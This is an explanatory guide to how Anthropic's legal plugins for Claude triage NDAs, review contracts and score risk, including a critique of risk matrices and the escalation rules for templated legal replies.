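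If the supplier refuses to drop the clause, the retailer might accept Anthropic's fallback, a 12-month ban on targeted recruitment. The NDA would still contain a non-solicitation clause, so Claude would mark it red again if someone ran the revised draft through the command. A lawyer would have to approve the compromise despite the red rating.

### Settling the overlaps in a playbook

The overlap on residuals matters more than the one on carve-outs. Suppose the supplier adds the missing carve-out and removes the recruitment clause. The NDA now meets every green condition, including the one that allows a narrow residuals clause. But a clause "narrowly scoped to unaided memory" is also on the yellow list. The retailer can sign the same day without a lawyer under the green rule, but a lawyer has to look at the clause first under the yellow rule.

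Anthropic's instructions have no tie-break rule, so Claude could reasonably choose either color, and two nearly identical NDAs might get different ones. Choosing the stricter color is safer, but the green condition would then have no effect for narrow residuals clauses. The argument for yellow is that these clauses are unusual in everyday business, which is why Common Paper's committee of lawyers left them out of its standard NDA. The committee noted, however, that some large companies and most venture investors insist on them.

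Other rules overlap in the same way. A workable requirement to mark documents passes the checklist but is on the yellow list. The lists also have gaps. An eight-year term falls between the yellow example of five years and the red threshold of ten, and a six-month term is too short for green but isn't mentioned under yellow or red.

A company can settle such cases by naming the color it wants in its playbook. For example, the retailer could write that a residuals clause is green if it excludes trade secrets and patentable information and grants no license, and red otherwise. It might choose red for a missing independent-development carve-out because it writes some of its own software. A restaurant chain that develops no software might choose yellow for the same NDA and have the reviewer add the carve-out. A company could resolve the remaining overlaps by adding an instruction for Claude to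 use the stricter color whenever two apply.

A company's playbook needs to assign colors to its positions because Anthropic's files don't specify whether the playbook or the built-in lists take priority when they differ. For instance, the sample playbook in *Legal Productivity Plugin* accepts a narrow residuals clause, which suggests a green rating, but doesn't define "narrow".

The sample also has only three carve-outs, leaving out prior possession and legal compulsion. A company that copies it unchanged would be telling Claude that an NDA doesn't need a legal-compulsion carve-out, although the built-in rules treat its absence as red. In Anthropic's *triage-nda* file, the checklist has all five carve-outs, but the defaults for companies without a playbook leave out prior possession. The defaults also set the standard term at two to three years, while the checklist sets it at one to three.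 A one-year term, the most common fixed length in Common Paper's data, therefore meets the checklist's standard but not the defaults'.

### Whether a lawyer has to see a green NDA

Anthropic's skill file says "No counsel review required" for green NDAs, and the README tells users to approve them directly. But a notice near the top of the skill file says qualified legal professionals should review all analysis before anyone relies on it. A company that signs an NDA because Claude marked it green is relying on that analysis, so it can't follow both instructions exactly unless a lawyer at least reads the report.

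The green instruction makes most sense as a rule about the NDA itself. A company's head of legal can decide in advance that a sales director may sign any NDA that meets certain conditions. The lawyer makes the legal judgment when setting those conditions and doesn't need to repeat it for each document, but someone still has to confirm that each NDA meets them.

The notice applies to Claude's analysis, including a finding that an NDA meets the conditions, so read literally it means a lawyer should check every report, whatever its color. On a looser reading, lawyers should check the method by approving the criteria, testing it on NDAs they have already reviewed, and looking at a sample of green results. This reading has some support from a line in the merged file, under which counsel should review any items "the user is uncertain about". That is weak protection if the user is a salesperson,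 who may not know that a carve-out is missing and so has no reason to feel uncertain.

The two instructions are most consistent if the legal team runs the command, as in the README's example, where the sales team sends the NDA to the legal team. A lawyer can then read Claude's short report and approve a green NDA without reviewing the whole document. "No counsel review" would then mean that nobody needs to refer the NDA further.

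If sales staff run the command and sign the NDA themselves, the instructions conflict, and the notice should take priority, at least until lawyers have approved the criteria and checked a good number of green results. An NDA that Claude wrongly marks green could be signed without anyone in the legal team knowing about the mistake, whereas one wrongly marked red is only delayed by a few days.

### The new rules in May 2026

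Anthropic's commercial plugin, released in May as part of Claude for Legal, kept the three colors but changed the rules considerably. Its *NDA Review* has no built-in positions on NDA terms because, Anthropic says, the law, the market and companies' tolerance for risk vary too much for fixed defaults to be safe.

The company now supplies its positions through the setup interview, with separate playbooks for buying and selling. An independent adaptation of the interview, Agnostic Skills for Legal's *Commercial Contracts — House Setup*, gives an idea of the questions. There, users choose which of the five carve-outs they require, and whether they accept narrow residuals clauses, reject them or decide case by case. If the playbook doesn't cover a term, Claude asks for the company's position and records it for the next NDA.

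An NDA is green only if it satisfies every position in the playbook and a lawyer has reviewed those positions. If no lawyer has reviewed them, Claude has to send the NDA to one. Yellow covers smaller departures from the playbook and terms it doesn't address. Red covers NDAs that contain anything on the company's "never accept" list or have a basic structure the company doesn't allow, such as a one-way NDA when the company requires a mutual one.

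The color of the supplier's first draft would therefore depend on the retailer's positions. If the retailer's lawyers accept narrow residuals clauses, that clause no longer prevents a green rating. The missing carve-out makes the draft red if they have ruled out signing without it, and yellow if they are willing to negotiate.

The recruitment clause was always red under the original rules. In the new plugin, any obligation beyond confidentiality makes an NDA yellow, "regardless of the NDA-term analysis". Anthropic probably meant yellow as the minimum, so the NDA would still be red if the retailer's playbook bans recruitment clauses, but read literally, the rule would keep it yellow.

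Claude also drafts less in the new version. It can suggest a simple edit, such as striking the recruitment clause, but must refer anything that needs new wording to the legal team. It would therefore refer the missing carve-out, while in the original plugin it suggests a fix. The new instructions have no estimates of how long each color takes. They add checks on who pays legal fees but have no separate check for fixed penalties, so a company that objects to such penalties should say so in its playbook.

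Anthropic also added advice on how the other side is likely to behave. Very large companies generally won't negotiate an NDA, so Claude should refer the decision on whether to accept their terms to someone senior. Startups will usually accept the company's own form, and using it may be quicker than correcting theirs.

There is still some conflict over legal review, though less than before. The new plugin's README, Anthropic's *Commercial Counsel Plugin*, says non-lawyers can sort NDAs themselves, with green meaning "route to signature", but it also calls every output a draft for attorney review. Anthropic's guide for legal organizations, published the same month, also says lawyers approve Claude's outputs before anything moves on.

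Anthropic added a check before signature. If the company's profile identifies the user as a non-lawyer, Claude has to explain that signing binds the company and ask whether the user has reviewed the NDA with an attorney. If they haven't, Claude writes a one-page summary for them to take to a lawyer. It must not continue without an explicit yes. Claude can't verify the answer, so a hurried salesperson could type "yes" without having consulted an attorney and go ahead. The original plugin lacks this check, so a company still using it would have to add one to its own copy.

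## How does it review a contract, propose changes and score risk?

In the */review-contract* file, Anthropic divides a contract review into eight steps:

1. Accept the contract.
2. Ask about the user's side, deadline, priorities and business background.
3. Load the company's playbook.
4. Analyze the contract clause by clause.
5. Grade each departure from the playbook green, yellow or red.
6. Draft replacement wording for the yellow and red clauses.
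7. Summarize the effect on the business, name the three biggest problems and suggest a negotiation strategy.
8. Recommend an approval route.

A copy of */review-contract* last updated in August 2026 has the same steps. The separate skill file that Anthropic published in February already had the same three colors, redline format and negotiation priorities.

### The twelve kinds of clause

In step 4, Claude identifies the type of contract, because the clauses that matter most in a software subscription differ from those in a consulting agreement. It then checks at least twelve kinds of clause and notes whether each is present, absent or unusual.

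| Clause | Main points to check |
|---|---|
| Limitation of liability | Size of the cap, exceptions to it, protection for one party or both, indirect losses |
| Indemnification | Events that trigger it, direction, cap, intellectual-property claims, data breaches |
| Intellectual property | Existing work, work created under the contract, licenses, transfers of rights |
| Data protection | Data processing agreement, subcontractors, notice of breaches, transfers abroad |
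| Confidentiality | Scope, length, carve-outs, return or destruction |
| Warranties | Scope, disclaimers, how long the promises last |
| Term and termination | Length, renewal, rights to leave, winding down |
| Governing law and disputes | Jurisdiction, place of hearing, court or arbitration |
| Insurance | Required cover, minimum amounts, proof |
| Assignment | Consent to a transfer, change of ownership, exceptions |
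| Events outside the parties' control | Scope, notice, rights to end the contract |
| Payment | Time to pay, late fees, taxes, price increases |

Anthropic adds detailed guidance only on the six that the sample playbook also covers: liability, indemnities, intellectual property, data protection, termination and governing law. For the other six, the file has only brief keywords like those in the table.

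For liability, Claude looks at more than the amount of the cap. With a $120,000 cap, the retailer could recover up to $360,000 for three separate failures if the cap applies per claim, but only $120,000 if it covers the whole contract. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses, the knock-on effects of a failure. If a court counts the retailer's lost sales as indirect, the retailer could recover nothing for them, whatever the cap. Claude should also flag a cap that is a small fraction of the fees, and exceptions that favor only the party that wrote the draft.

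With indemnities, Claude checks which events trigger the promise, whether it has a limit, and who controls the defense and any settlement. If the retailer has promised to cover claims against the supplier but has no say in the defense, the supplier could agree to a generous settlement that the retailer has to pay. Anthropic also lists indemnities for "any breach" and indemnities that continue forever after the contract ends as common problems.

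Data protection matters to the retailer if the stock-control software holds customers' names and delivery addresses. Claude checks who decides how the data is used and who only handles it, whether the supplier can bring in subcontractors without telling the retailer, and what happens to the data when the contract ends. It should flag a contract that gives the supplier ten days to report a breach, because Anthropic gives 72 hours as the limit under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. If the supplier processes personal data but offers no data processing agreement, the clause is red.

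### Why Claude reads the whole contract first

Claude reads the whole contract before it flags anything because clauses interact. A general liability cap can limit an otherwise unlimited indemnity, but an exception elsewhere can remove that limit. Suppose section 8 of the supplier's draft caps both parties' liability at $120,000, exactly the retailer's standard position. In section 14, the retailer promises to indemnify the supplier for any breach of the agreement, and a line in an appendix excludes indemnities from the cap. Someone who graded section 8 on its own would mark it green, even though the retailer's liability for a breach is unlimited.

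Claude also has to consider whether the contract is balanced overall. A low cap may be tolerable in a cheap contract that the retailer can leave on 30 days' notice, but much less so in a five-year contract it can't end early.

For contracts of more than 50 pages, Claude can offer to review the most important sections first and the rest afterward. The early results are provisional, since Claude may not have read the appendix yet. The review can also be incomplete when a contract incorporates a data processing agreement by giving only its web address. Anthropic's *Vendor Agreement Review*, part of the commercial plugin released in May, requires Claude to distinguish an unread agreement from a missing one. If the agreement is unread, Claude must say that its data-protection analysis is partial and offer to fetch the document or pass it to the privacy plugin.

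### One liability cap from both sides

With fees of $120,000 a year, the retailer's standard cap is $120,000 and its acceptable range is $60,000 to $240,000. The supplier's column below assumes the supplier runs the same command with the same figures in its own playbook.

| Cap in the draft | Months of fees | Retailer's result | Supplier's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180,000 | 18 | Green | Yellow |
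| $120,000 | 12 | Green | Green |
| $60,000 | 6 | Yellow | Green |
| $30,000 | 3 | Red | Green |

Green covers clauses that match the standard position or improve on it, and small variations that add no material risk. Anthropic's example is an 18-month cap against a 12-month standard, which it calls "better for the customer". Claude notes the clause and suggests no change.

A $60,000 cap is yellow because it is below the standard but within the range. Claude proposes new wording, adds a fallback and compares the effects of accepting and negotiating the clause. If the retailer accepted the cap, it would recover at most half of what its standard terms allow after a large loss. A $30,000 cap is red, so Claude also has to describe the usual market position and estimate the exposure.

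The $180,000 cap is worse for the supplier because its customer is more likely to suffer a large loss, and the higher cap adds $60,000 to what the supplier might have to pay. The cap is worse than the supplier's standard but within its range, which makes it yellow, and Claude would propose lowering it to $120,000. The result therefore depends on the answer to the question about sides in step 2. In the README for the May plugin, Anthropic says that answer flips nearly every playbook position, from caps and indemnities to termination rights and ownership.

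The sample playbook in *Legal Productivity Plugin* has one set of positions, without specifying which side they suit. A liability cap of $300,000 could therefore be rated green because it is better than the retailer's standard, or red because it is outside the range of six to 24 months' fees. The sample cap also applies to both parties, so a higher cap raises the amount the retailer might owe, for example if its staff leak the supplier's product plans. A company that mostly buys could write "at least six months' fees for the supplier's liability" and set its own maximum separately.

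One-way indemnities have the same problem. Anthropic's review file lists a one-way indemnity for intellectual-property claims as an example of yellow, while the sample playbook makes any one-way indemnity an escalation trigger. Red should prevail, because its definition includes anything that meets a trigger in the playbook. But an indemnity given only by the supplier benefits the retailer, so sending it to senior counsel wastes time. The playbook should specify which party gives the indemnity.

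### A redline in the tool's format

For each yellow or red clause, Claude fills in six fields. If the supplier's draft has the $60,000 cap, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause | Section 8.2, limitation of liability |
| Current language | "Each party's total liability under this agreement will not exceed six (6) times the monthly fee." |
| Proposed redline | "Each party's total liability under this agreement will not exceed ~~six (6)~~ **twelve (12)** times the monthly fee." |
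| Rationale | A cap equal to one year's fees reflects the annual value of the agreement and protects both parties equally. |
| Priority | Should-have |
| Fallback | Nine times the monthly fee ($90,000) |

The wording must be ready to insert, and the rationale must be suitable for the other side's lawyers to read. The priority and the fallback are for the retailer only. The report lists all six fields together, so someone has to remove those two before sending it to the supplier. Otherwise, the supplier would learn that the retailer will settle for $90,000.

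Anthropic asks for balanced redlines because overly aggressive ones slow negotiations, but the original file doesn't limit how much of a clause Claude may rewrite. *Vendor Agreement Review* adds a rule that Claude should replace a single word if that is enough, otherwise a phrase, then a sentence, and a whole clause only if smaller edits would be harder to read than a fresh draft. The supplier's lawyer can then quickly see that the retailer wants "twelve" instead of "six" and has no objection to the rest.

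The lawyer has to copy these changes from the report into the contract, but a user can instead ask Claude for a marked-up file. In Anthropic's *Contract redlining and negotiation*, a published example outside the plugin, a small company requests an exact copy of a supplier's contract with tracked changes and margin comments. Claude makes 19 edits and lists among the main gains a liability cap of twelve months' fees, where the draft had no limit. Claude's summary doesn't specify whose liability is capped. The cap helps the customer only if it limits what the customer owes, and a cap on the supplier's liability would make the customer worse off.

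### What to insist on and what to trade

The colors show how far a clause departs from the playbook. Anthropic adds three tiers that tell the negotiator what to fight for:

- Must-haves are points without which the company can't sign, such as adequate liability protection, required data-protection terms and control of its core intellectual property.
- Should-haves affect the company's risk but leave room to negotiate. They include adjustments to a cap within the acceptable range, the scope of indemnities and the right to leave.
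- Nice-to-haves are improvements the company can give up, such as its preferred governing law when the alternative is acceptable, or small changes to definitions.

Claude should advise the negotiator to raise the must-haves first and to give up nice-to-haves in return for should-haves. Nobody should concede a must-have without escalating it first. Raising the $30,000 cap is a must-have because that cap leaves the retailer materially underprotected. If the cap were $60,000, raising it would be a should-have, and the retailer could accept the supplier's choice of Delaware law in return for a $120,000 cap.

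This is ordinary negotiating advice, but Claude can apply it only if it knows something about the deal. A large software company may refuse all changes, which would make a long list of should-haves useless. The original file includes an instruction to adjust the tone to the relationship, such as one with a new supplier or a strategic partner. The May plugin has Claude note at the start whether the other side is likely to negotiate. It also has Claude list the terms that are better than the company's standard, which the negotiator can offer to give up later.

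### The parts of a cap beyond its amount

The biggest change in the May instructions concerns liability. "The cap amount is the least important part of the cap," according to *Vendor Agreement Review*. Claude must now report separately on direct and indirect losses, the fees used to calculate the cap, the exceptions, and the company's position for each, instead of reducing the clause to a single comparison with the playbook.

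The size of a liability cap depends on its exact wording. Suppose the contract caps liability at "fees paid in the preceding twelve months", and the software fails after the retailer has paid for three months. The cap is then $30,000, the same amount that Claude would have marked red if the cap had been "three months' fees". If the cap is based on the fees payable for the contract year, it is $120,000. After three years, a cap based on all fees ever paid would be $360,000. The sample playbook in the original plugin sets its standard at twelve months of fees "paid/payable", which leaves open whether the cap counts fees paid or fees payable. Claude must now quote the contract's exact words and flag them if they could mean more than one thing.

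Exceptions to the cap can matter as much. If data breaches, intellectual-property claims and leaks of confidential information are all excluded, the cap no longer limits the claims that most often arise in software disputes. The retailer could then recover more than the cap from the supplier, but could also owe more than the cap if it is the one liable.

The newer file also requires Claude to check first for the company's one absolute deal-breaker, such as a supplier training AI on a retailer's customer data. Anthropic says Claude should stop the detailed review if it finds one, but its template for that situation introduces a detailed review "for completeness", so users may or may not get it. If the main document doesn't state the contract's value, Claude must ask for it, because a wrong guess could send the contract to the wrong approver. Claude must also warn the lawyer if a playbook position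 may be unenforceable under the governing law, as with non-compete clauses in California.

### Scoring a legal risk

A contract review checks how far a clause departs from the company's position, but doesn't estimate how likely the clause is to cause a loss. For that, the original plugin has a separate skill, Anthropic's *Legal Risk Assessment Skill*, which also covers matters without a contract, such as a threatened lawsuit or a regulator's letter. The skill uses a risk matrix, a grid that combines the severity of an event with its likelihood.

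Claude rates both from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Anthropic describes severity partly in terms of money, as a percentage of the contract's value, and also by disruption, publicity and regulators' interest. Applied to the retailer's $120,000 contract, the percentages give these amounts:

| Severity | Remote (1) | Unlikely (2) | Possible (3) | Likely (4) | Almost certain (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
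| Critical (5): over $30,000 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| High (4): $6,000 to $30,000 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Moderate (3): $1,200 to $6,000 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Low (2): under $1,200 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Negligible (1): no material loss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The score puts the risk in one of four color bands, each with its own actions:

| Score | Color | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
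| 1 to 4 | Green | Accept the risk, record it and look again quarterly or yearly |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | Negotiate or add controls, name a responsible person, tell the business and review monthly or after a set event |
| 10 to 15 | Orange | Brief senior counsel and business leaders, write a plan to reduce the risk and another in case it happens, and review weekly |
| 16 to 25 | Red | Brief the general counsel and top executives at once, hire outside counsel, form a response team, preserve evidence and review at least daily |

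Claude can write a memo that explains both ratings and lists the factors that raise or lower the risk, the options, and the risk that would remain afterward. It can also prepare an entry for the team's risk register, a running list with an owner and a review date for each item.

### When to hire outside counsel

The same skill makes an outside lawyer mandatory, regardless of the risk score, for any lawsuit, any government inquiry, possible criminal liability, matters that could affect securities filings, and anything that needs the board's approval or attention.

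It strongly recommends outside counsel for unsettled law, unfamiliar or conflicting jurisdictions, exposure above the company's tolerance, mergers, new regulations that require a compliance program, and specialties the team lacks, such as antitrust. It suggests that the company consider outside counsel for serious contract disputes, discrimination or whistleblower claims, possible data breaches, intellectual-property disputes and disagreements with insurers. When Claude recommends an outside firm, it should also suggest checking the firm's experience, conflicts of interest and fees.

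These rules catch matters that might be missed because they score low, but they can conflict with the colors. For example, a customer's $300 small-claims suit against the retailer could be rated negligible in severity and likely to succeed. Its score of 4 is green, which requires no escalation, but the rules require outside counsel for any lawsuit. Few companies would hire a law firm for a $300 claim, so a team should set a minimum amount for that rule.

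### Criticism of risk matrices

Risk matrices are common in engineering, defense and project management, but they have had serious critics for years. The best known, Louis Anthony Cox, examined their mathematical properties in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, under 10%). A matrix can give very different risks the same rating and rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Two people may also reach opposite ratings for the same risk, because the categories require judgment.

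Anthropic's grid has the same weaknesses. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the supplier leaks the retailer's customer records, at a cost of $500,000. This risk is critical but remote, so it scores 5. Suppose there is also a 95% chance that incorrect invoices cost the retailer $200 of staff time. This risk is negligible but almost certain, so it scores 5 too. Both are yellow and get the same monthly review. But multiplying each loss by its probability gives an average loss of $5,000 for the leak, about 26 times the $190 for the invoices.

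The scores can even rank a smaller average loss above a larger one. A 95% chance of a $1,000 overcharge is low in severity and almost certain, so it scores 10 and is rated orange. Senior counsel would get a briefing on an average loss of $950, while the $5,000 leak stays yellow. The probabilities here are assumptions, because Anthropic describes likelihood only in words such as "some precedent exists", which one lawyer could easily read as 10% and another as 40%.

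Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random ranking if severe events tend to be rare and minor ones frequent. This pattern is quite common, according to Eight to Late's blog post explaining the proof, *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009). Legal work fits the pattern well, since a company has many small billing disputes and few ruinous lawsuits.

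The post also sets out Cox's rules for a consistent matrix. Every risk in the top color should exceed every risk in the bottom color, a small change shouldn't move a risk straight from bottom to top, and equal risks should get equal colors at the extremes. These rules require every box in the lowest row and the lowest column to be green, because "remote" includes chances close to zero, at which even a critical loss is a tiny risk on average. In Anthropic's grid, only the two corner boxes that score 5 break this rule.

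The theorem is only a rough test here because it assumes evenly spaced scales, and Anthropic's are uneven. Few lawyers would want to rate a possible catastrophe green anyway, so yellow seems the better choice for the remote leak. The theorem does give a good reason to move the invoices to green.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and criticizes the use of multiplication. The numbers 1 to 5 are ranks, like places in a race. They show order but not the distance between levels, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. On Anthropic's severity scale, for example, the number rises by a third from moderate to high, from 3 to 4, but the top of the loss range rises fivefold, from $6,000 to $30,000. The highest level has no upper limit, so a loss of $31,000 and one of $500,000 get the same rating.

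Labels like these also confuse readers. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized online experiments with 2,699 people, in which matrices didn't always work better than plain text. People understood matrices better when the labels grew as fast as the quantities they stood for, as in 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Sutherland and Protopopescu's leaflet on this research, *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, reports that people got 7 of 18 comparisons right with a standard matrix and 11 with a redesigned one. The participants were members of the public judging flood risks, so lawyers may do better with risks they know.

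The leaflet also describes a bias toward moving risks from one color to another, which is strongest in people who are good with numbers. A legal team could show this bias by cutting one risk's score from 10 to 8, which turns it from orange to yellow, when the same effort would make a larger cut to another risk, from 15 to 12, but leave it orange.

### The case for using them anyway

In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017) accepts most of Cox's points but argues that they concern a use for which matrices are unsuitable. A matrix gives relative priorities and doesn't measure loss. Someone has to deal with any risk among the ten most serious, so it hardly matters whether it ranks third or fourth. Talbot thinks most of the flaws arise only if people use a matrix on its own, without defining terms clearly or considering costs and benefits. Talbot also values the discussion that the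 ratings prompt.

*Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, takes a similar position. Matrices are good for ranking the issues that affect one system and for deciding which managers should see them, but "not effective for understanding absolute risk". They are also of little use for judging the total risk from many small issues. The guidance warns that people may skew their estimates to avoid scrutiny, or split one risk into several that each look smaller.

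The defense is convincing for a list of problems in a single contract. It is weaker across contracts, because Anthropic ties severity to each contract's value. A $31,000 loss is critical in the retailer's software contract but low in a $10 million deal, where it is 0.3% of the value. Even if only the order of the scores matters, that order depends on how the severity and likelihood ratings are combined. Talbot says that adding them would set the same priorities as multiplying them, but in Anthropic's grid it wouldn't. Multiplying gives a critical, remote risk a score of 5 and a moderate, unlikely one a score of 6. Adding gives them 6 and 5, which reverses their order.

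Evidence that matrices improve decisions is also hard to find. An article in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, describes a paper whose authors looked for published studies showing this and found none. For a small legal team, the sensible use of Anthropic's matrix is to decide which matters to look at first. To set aside money or choose between two costly precautions, the team should estimate the amounts and probabilities directly. The memo helps in either case because it records the reasons for each rating, so a colleague can challenge them.

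### Two meanings of red

The contract review and the risk skill share three color names but use them differently. For example, a broad one-way indemnity with no cap is red in the contract review, while uncapped indemnification "in a material area" is an example of orange in the risk skill.

Both results can be right. The contract review checks whether the clause is acceptable, and an uncapped indemnity isn't, however unlikely a claim may be. The risk score depends on that likelihood. If the possible loss is critical, the indemnity scores 5 (yellow) when a claim is remote, 10 (orange) when it is unlikely, 15 (also orange) when it is possible, and 20 (red) when it is likely.

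An uncapped indemnity that is red in the review and orange in the risk score should go to a senior lawyer under either rating. The colors are more likely to confuse the lawyer's colleagues. Red in a contract review can mean that a senior lawyer needs to approve one clause, while red in a risk assessment means briefing top executives and hiring outside counsel immediately. A sales manager who sees both reports could easily overreact to the first or take the second too lightly. A team that uses both should label each color with its source, or write "escalate clause" and "critical risk" instead.

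In the May plugin, Claude grades contract clauses on four levels without multiplying scores. A clause is critical if the company never accepts the term, high if it falls outside the range of fallbacks, medium if it falls within that range but short of the standard, and low if the playbook tolerates it. The retailer's $30,000 cap is high, unless the company has such caps on its "never accept" list, which would make it critical. The $60,000 cap is medium. Claude rates business friction separately, on a scale from invisible to blocking deals, so it can flag a legally minor clause that could still hold up a sale.

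## How does it draft routine replies and handle correspondence?

In-house lawyers answer many similar letters and emails. The plugin's `/respond` command, called `legal-response` in later versions, drafts these replies. Claude checks that the matter is routine enough for a template and fills one in. The user then decides whether to send it.

### From inquiry to draft

In Anthropic's *legal-response*, as it stood in May 2026, Claude works through a reply in this order:

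1. Identify the type of inquiry. The user can name it in the command, as in `/legal-response dsr` for a personal-data request. Otherwise, Claude shows the categories and asks.
2. Load the company's template for that type from the playbook file or a templates folder.
3. Check the escalation triggers, and stop if one applies.
4. Ask the user for the facts, such as names, dates and the law that applies.
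5. Draft the reply.
6. Show the draft to the user before suggesting that anyone send it.

The tool's output lists a recipient, a subject line and the reply, followed by the result of the escalation check and any follow-up tasks, such as logging the request. The February version, Anthropic's *Canned Responses Skill*, says someone should review each reply before sending it but doesn't specify who. The May version says the reviewer should be a qualified legal professional.

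The skill contains outlines of only two templates, an answer to a personal-data request and a litigation-hold notice, and the sample playbook has a heading for templates but no text under it. If Claude finds no template, it tells the user, offers to help write one and suggests a basic structure for the reply. A finished template should specify when to use it and when not to, which details change each time, who approved it and when someone last checked it. If the user edits a draft, Claude should suggest making the same change to the template.

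Anthropic's guide for legal organizations recommends that teams point Claude at their inbox and request queue to find out what it could help with. A team could use the same search to decide which templates to write first.

### Seven kinds of reply

Both versions have the same seven categories:

| Category | Replies it covers |
|---|---|
| Personal-data requests | Acknowledgment, identity check, confirmation that the company has done what the person asked, partial or full refusal, notice of an extension |
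| Litigation holds | First notice, reminder, change of scope, release |
| Privacy questions | Cookies, the privacy policy, data sharing, children's data, transfers abroad |
| Supplier questions | Contract status, amendments, compliance certificates, audits, proof of insurance |
| NDA requests | Sending the company's form, accepting the other side's with changes, declining, renewing |
| Subpoenas (legal orders to produce documents or testimony) | Acknowledgment, objection, request for more time, cover letter |
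| Insurance notices | New claim, further information, reply to an insurer that has reserved the right not to pay |

A single personal-data request can require several of these replies. The company may first acknowledge the request, then ask for proof of identity, and finally report what it has deleted. The template should name the law that applies and the date by which the company will answer. It should also tell the person how to prove their identity, whom to contact, and that they have a right to complain to a regulator.

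A litigation hold, also called a discovery hold, is an order to keep possible evidence. Suppose a delivery firm threatens to sue the retailer over unpaid invoices. Claude asks for the matter's name and reference number, the employees who must keep documents, the scope of the hold, its start date and the outside lawyer's contact details. The notice tells the accounts staff to keep, for example, all emails, chat messages and spreadsheets about the firm's deliveries since June 2025. It forbids them to delete or alter anything relevant, gives a date by which they must confirm they have read it, and names someone who can answer questions. Anthropic's outline also has space for instructions on particular systems, such as how to turn off automatic deletion in the retailer's chat program.

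Claude has similar lists of questions for supplier queries and NDA requests. For the other three categories, it has to rely on the details the company's template asks for.

Anthropic wants replies to be professional and clear, without heavy legal language when the reader is a business colleague. Claude should adjust the tone to the audience, the relationship, and the sensitivity and urgency of the matter. A supplier of ten years who asks for an insurance certificate might get two friendly sentences. If the same supplier has accused the retailer of breaking the contract, the reply should be formal and admit nothing, and a lawyer should write it. Claude also has to check that the laws, deadlines and legal terms are right for where the recipient lives.

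### When Claude has to stop

Eight triggers apply to every category. Claude must not write an ordinary templated reply if:

- the matter involves potential litigation or a regulatory investigation;
- the inquiry comes from a regulator, another government agency or law enforcement;
- the reply could bind the company or waive one of its rights;
- there is potential criminal liability;
- the media are involved or are likely to be;
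- the team has never handled such a matter before;
- several jurisdictions have conflicting requirements;
- the matter involves executives or board members.

When Claude detects a trigger, it must stop work on the templated reply, alert the user, explain which trigger applies and why it matters, and recommend who should take over, such as senior counsel or an outside firm. It must also offer a draft labeled "DRAFT - FOR COUNSEL REVIEW ONLY".

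Five of the seven categories have further triggers of their own. The May version has these:

| Category | Claude also stops if |
|---|---|
| Personal-data requests | The request involves a child, a regulator, a current or former employee in a dispute, data under a litigation hold, or health, biometric or genetic data; its scope is unusually broad; or local law has unique requirements |
| Litigation holds | There may be criminal liability; the scope is unclear, disputed or too wide; there was an earlier hold in the same or a related matter; the hold conflicts with a duty to delete data or seriously disrupts business; or an employee objects to the scope |
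| Supplier questions | There is a dispute or a possible breach, a threat to sue or end the contract, a question of regulatory compliance, a possible binding commitment, or an ongoing negotiation |
| NDA requests | The other side is a competitor, the NDA may be for a merger, or it covers classified government information or an unusual subject such as AI training data |
| Subpoenas | Always |

The February version had no separate triggers for NDA requests. Neither version has separate triggers for privacy questions or insurance notices, so only the eight general triggers apply to them.

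Some of the triggers are very broad. Accepting another company's NDA creates a binding commitment, so Claude should stop there, even though it has a reply category for accepting NDAs. A new legal department's first deletion request should go to a lawyer, however simple it is, because the team has never handled one. That is sensible for the first request, but Claude can know that the team has handled others only if the user says so or the team's files show it. The phrase "unique requirements" is also vague, and could cover California's separate deadline for confirming receipt of a request. Anthropic itself warns, in its advice on writing templates, that "vague triggers are not useful".

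### Why every litigation hold stops

A company issues a litigation hold when it expects or faces a lawsuit, so every hold involves potential litigation. Read literally, the first general trigger would therefore prevent Claude from ever preparing an ordinary hold notice. Anthropic probably didn't intend this, because its separate triggers for holds, such as a disputed scope, would then have no purpose.

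The May version made the problem worse for later notices. Under the February version, Claude had to stop if there were earlier holds in related matters. Anthropic widened this to earlier holds in "the same or related matter". Reminders, changes of scope and releases all follow an earlier hold in the same matter, so Claude would have a second reason to stop each time.

Each stop is a minor interruption, since Claude still offers a marked draft and the user may well be the lawyer who has to review it. The greater danger is that lawyers get used to seeing a warning on every litigation hold. They could then easily click past the further warning Claude raises when an employee objects to the hold's scope.

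A team should therefore add an exception for holds, such as "Potential litigation alone is not a reason to stop a hold notice if a named lawyer has approved the matter, the people and the scope." A second line could allow reminders that repeat an approved notice unchanged. A lawyer should always approve releases, because employees may delete documents as soon as they receive one. These lines are safest in the skill file, next to the trigger. Templates can have their own triggers, but Anthropic doesn't say whether those override the general ones.

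Anthropic says subpoenas always need a lawyer, and a team should keep that rule unchanged. Companies often notify an insurer because somebody has threatened to sue, so the rule for insurance notices may need the same kind of exception as the rule for holds.

### A customer's deletion request

Suppose a customer emails the retailer on Tuesday 10 March 2026 and asks it to delete their personal data. The retailer's deadline for answering depends on where the customer lives.

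For a customer in the EU, Article 12(3) of the GDPR gives the retailer one month from receipt of the request to respond. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long does an organisation have to respond to my access request?*, the retailer can take up to two more months if the request is complex, but it must tell the customer why within the first month. The commission's page is about requests for copies of data, but Article 12(3) also covers deletion requests.

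California's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2026), sets the deadlines for requests from state residents, and its current regulations took effect on 1 January. A company covered by the law must confirm receipt within 10 business days and answer within 45 calendar days. It can take another 45 days if it gives notice and a reason.

| Step | EU customer | California customer |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm receipt | No separate deadline | 24 March |
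| Answer | 10 April | 24 April |
| Answer after the longest extension | 10 June | 8 June |

The 45 days are the 21 left in March plus 24 in April. They run from the day the request arrives, so the retailer doesn't get extra time if the customer takes two weeks to prove their identity.

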